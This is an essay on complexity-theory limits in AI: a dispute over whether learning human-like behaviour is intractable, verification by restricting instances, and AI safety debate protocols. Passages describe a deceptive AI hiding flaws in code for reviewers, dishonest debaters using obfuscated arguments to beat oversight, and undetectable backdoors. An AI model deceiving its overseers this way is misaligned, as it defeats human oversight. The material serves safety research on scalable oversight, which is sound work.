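A dispute about what machine learning can achieve also depends on who selects the instance. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation s and a human behaviour, drawn from a distribution D. Ingenia must find a program A, of limited length, for which

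Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of a situation's description. Random guessing scores |B_s|/|B|. The program must beat that score by a margin ε(n), which can be small but must be at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p.

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of questions with yes/no answers, with a promise that either some short, efficient program answers every question correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that deciding which of the two is true is intractable. If Ingenia had an efficient method, someone could run it on these questions and test the resulting program on new ones. A score clearly above chance would mean that a perfect program exists,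 so the method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that fail to capture human behaviour even approximately.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof uses no facts about people and allows D to be any distribution that an efficient program can sample. If we replaced "human behaviour" with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, the same argument would prove that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this since 2012. The argument would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones.

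To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that the particular distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, when every clause might have only two literals, which would make it easy to solve.

The following calculation, which is not Guerzhoy's, supports this reply. A chessboard has 4,096 possible pairs of starting and destination squares. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and a person might play any of five of them. A random pair of squares matches one of those five about 0.12% of the time, and a random legal move does so about 17% of the time. If 1% of human situations were chess positions like this, a program that made random legal moves in chess and guessed everywhere else would beat chance by about 0.17 percentage points overall. If chess kept the same share as situations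 became more complex, the margin would not shrink, so this program would meet the condition without resembling a human mind.

van Rooij and colleagues set the bar this low to make their result stronger. They describe it as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have messier data and need much better results. Guerzhoy answers that allowing every distribution may also make the problem harder than the real one, so the theorem doesn't give a lower bound.

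One way to repair the proof would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For example, people can carry out encryption algorithms, and nobody could learn to predict a person's encrypted messages from data that leave out the secret key. Guerzhoy considers this task unnatural and of little relevance to intelligence. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

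### Choosing instances that are easy to check

A designer can avoid hard instances by using only formulas with two literals per clause. The clause "a or b" means that if either a or b is false, the other must be true. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable x, chains of these implications lead from "x is true" to "x is false" and back. A computer can check for such chains in time proportional to the length of the formula. This approach works only if every rule can be expressed in two-literal clauses, and some rules need longer ones.

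Designers of AI systems face the same trade-off. They can limit a controller to a few inputs, cap its outputs, write short specifications and discard any network their verifier cannot finish checking. Yao accepts this as one of three options, alongside tolerating some risk and finding new methods, but it limits what the system can do. The theorems don't show how much capability designers would have to give up.

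The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes studying models as small circuits that call subroutines whose details nobody fully understands. Most encryption needs large circuits, so AISI asks whether this assumption would change the known results about undetectable backdoors. If it did, the size of the top-level circuit might be a parameter worth keeping small. An auditor would still have to consider backdoors hidden in the subroutines.

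### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Designers have less control over the instances when those instances are an AI system's outputs. If a system writes a large program that a person has to review, the system has selected what the reviewer must check. A deceptive system could write the program so that a flaw is hard to find.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and co-workers proposed *debate*, a training method meant to make such checks easier. One AI system defends an answer, another criticizes it, and a human judge decides who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the critic challenges a single step that uses a software library. They end up disagreeing about which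 version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious weakness of debate, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent can't find the false one. Suppose a number N is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges, and claims separately for each range that it contains no factor of N.

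Exactly one of these claims is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of the ranges. The honest debater knows this but can't tell which one without factoring N, and a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know the factors, so unlike the maker of a planted instance, it can benefit from a hard problem that it can't solve itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments on debate. These experiments are better evidence for the adversarial argument than the Hugging Face attack, because the debaters could not find the flaws in the arguments, whereas the agents in the attack found their loopholes quickly. The experiments still don't prove that no efficient method could have found the flaws.

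### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which the opponent no longer has to find the false subclaim. A *prover* splits its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

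The estimator can assign each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent with N being composite, since they allow exactly one range to contain a factor. Without factoring N, the prover can't identify a range where the estimate is badly wrong, so it loses.

However, the prover also loses if it uses this argument when N is prime. A dishonest estimator can again give each range 99.9%, although the correct figure is now 100%. Each estimate is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points, too little for the prover to gain much by challenging it. But over 1,000 ranges these errors add up to 100 percentage points, so the estimates are consistent with the whole claim being false.

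Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not greatly affect the truth of the main claim. The 1,000 ranges fail this requirement, but there is a stable argument about N. A standard primality test uses randomly chosen numbers. A prime passes every time, while a composite number passes each test with probability at most 1/4. The prover can run 100 such tests and claim that most succeed. Taking 0.1 percentage points off each probability lowers the expected number of successes from 100 to 99.9, which does not change the conclusion.

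The paper's first main theorem is that an honest prover will win against any dishonest estimator if it finds one stable way to split its claim into subclaims it can solve. The second is that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, with about as much computation as the prover uses. True claims that have only unstable arguments lose, because the protocol can't distinguish them from false ones. An earlier preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the authors found and fixed.

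An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Prover-estimator debate avoids this work by restricting the instances to those with stable arguments.

It is unclear how many real questions meet this restriction. AISI expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater who misreads the question at the start may get everything afterward wrong. The theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, knows where such points are. AISI considers this unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

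Stability can also depend on independent evidence. The prover might offer 100 tests of a program, each with a 5% chance of being misleading. Most of them are extremely unlikely to mislead if they are independent, but if they all rely on the same assumption, there may be a 5% chance that it is wrong and they all mislead. AISI lists judging independence as an open problem and notes that human judges' biases are highly correlated.

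The main results also cover only questions whose "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that a computer can check in limited time with the help of human judgments. "Does any input make this model cause harm?" may not qualify, because its "no" answers have no known short proofs in general. A prover can defend a model's safety in such a debate only if the prover can write down a reason why the model is safe.

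Finally, the guarantee depends on training an estimator that plays well. AISI says the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm, and suspects that this is unavoidable in general. Developers would use ordinary training instead, and only experiments can show whether it finds good enough estimators.
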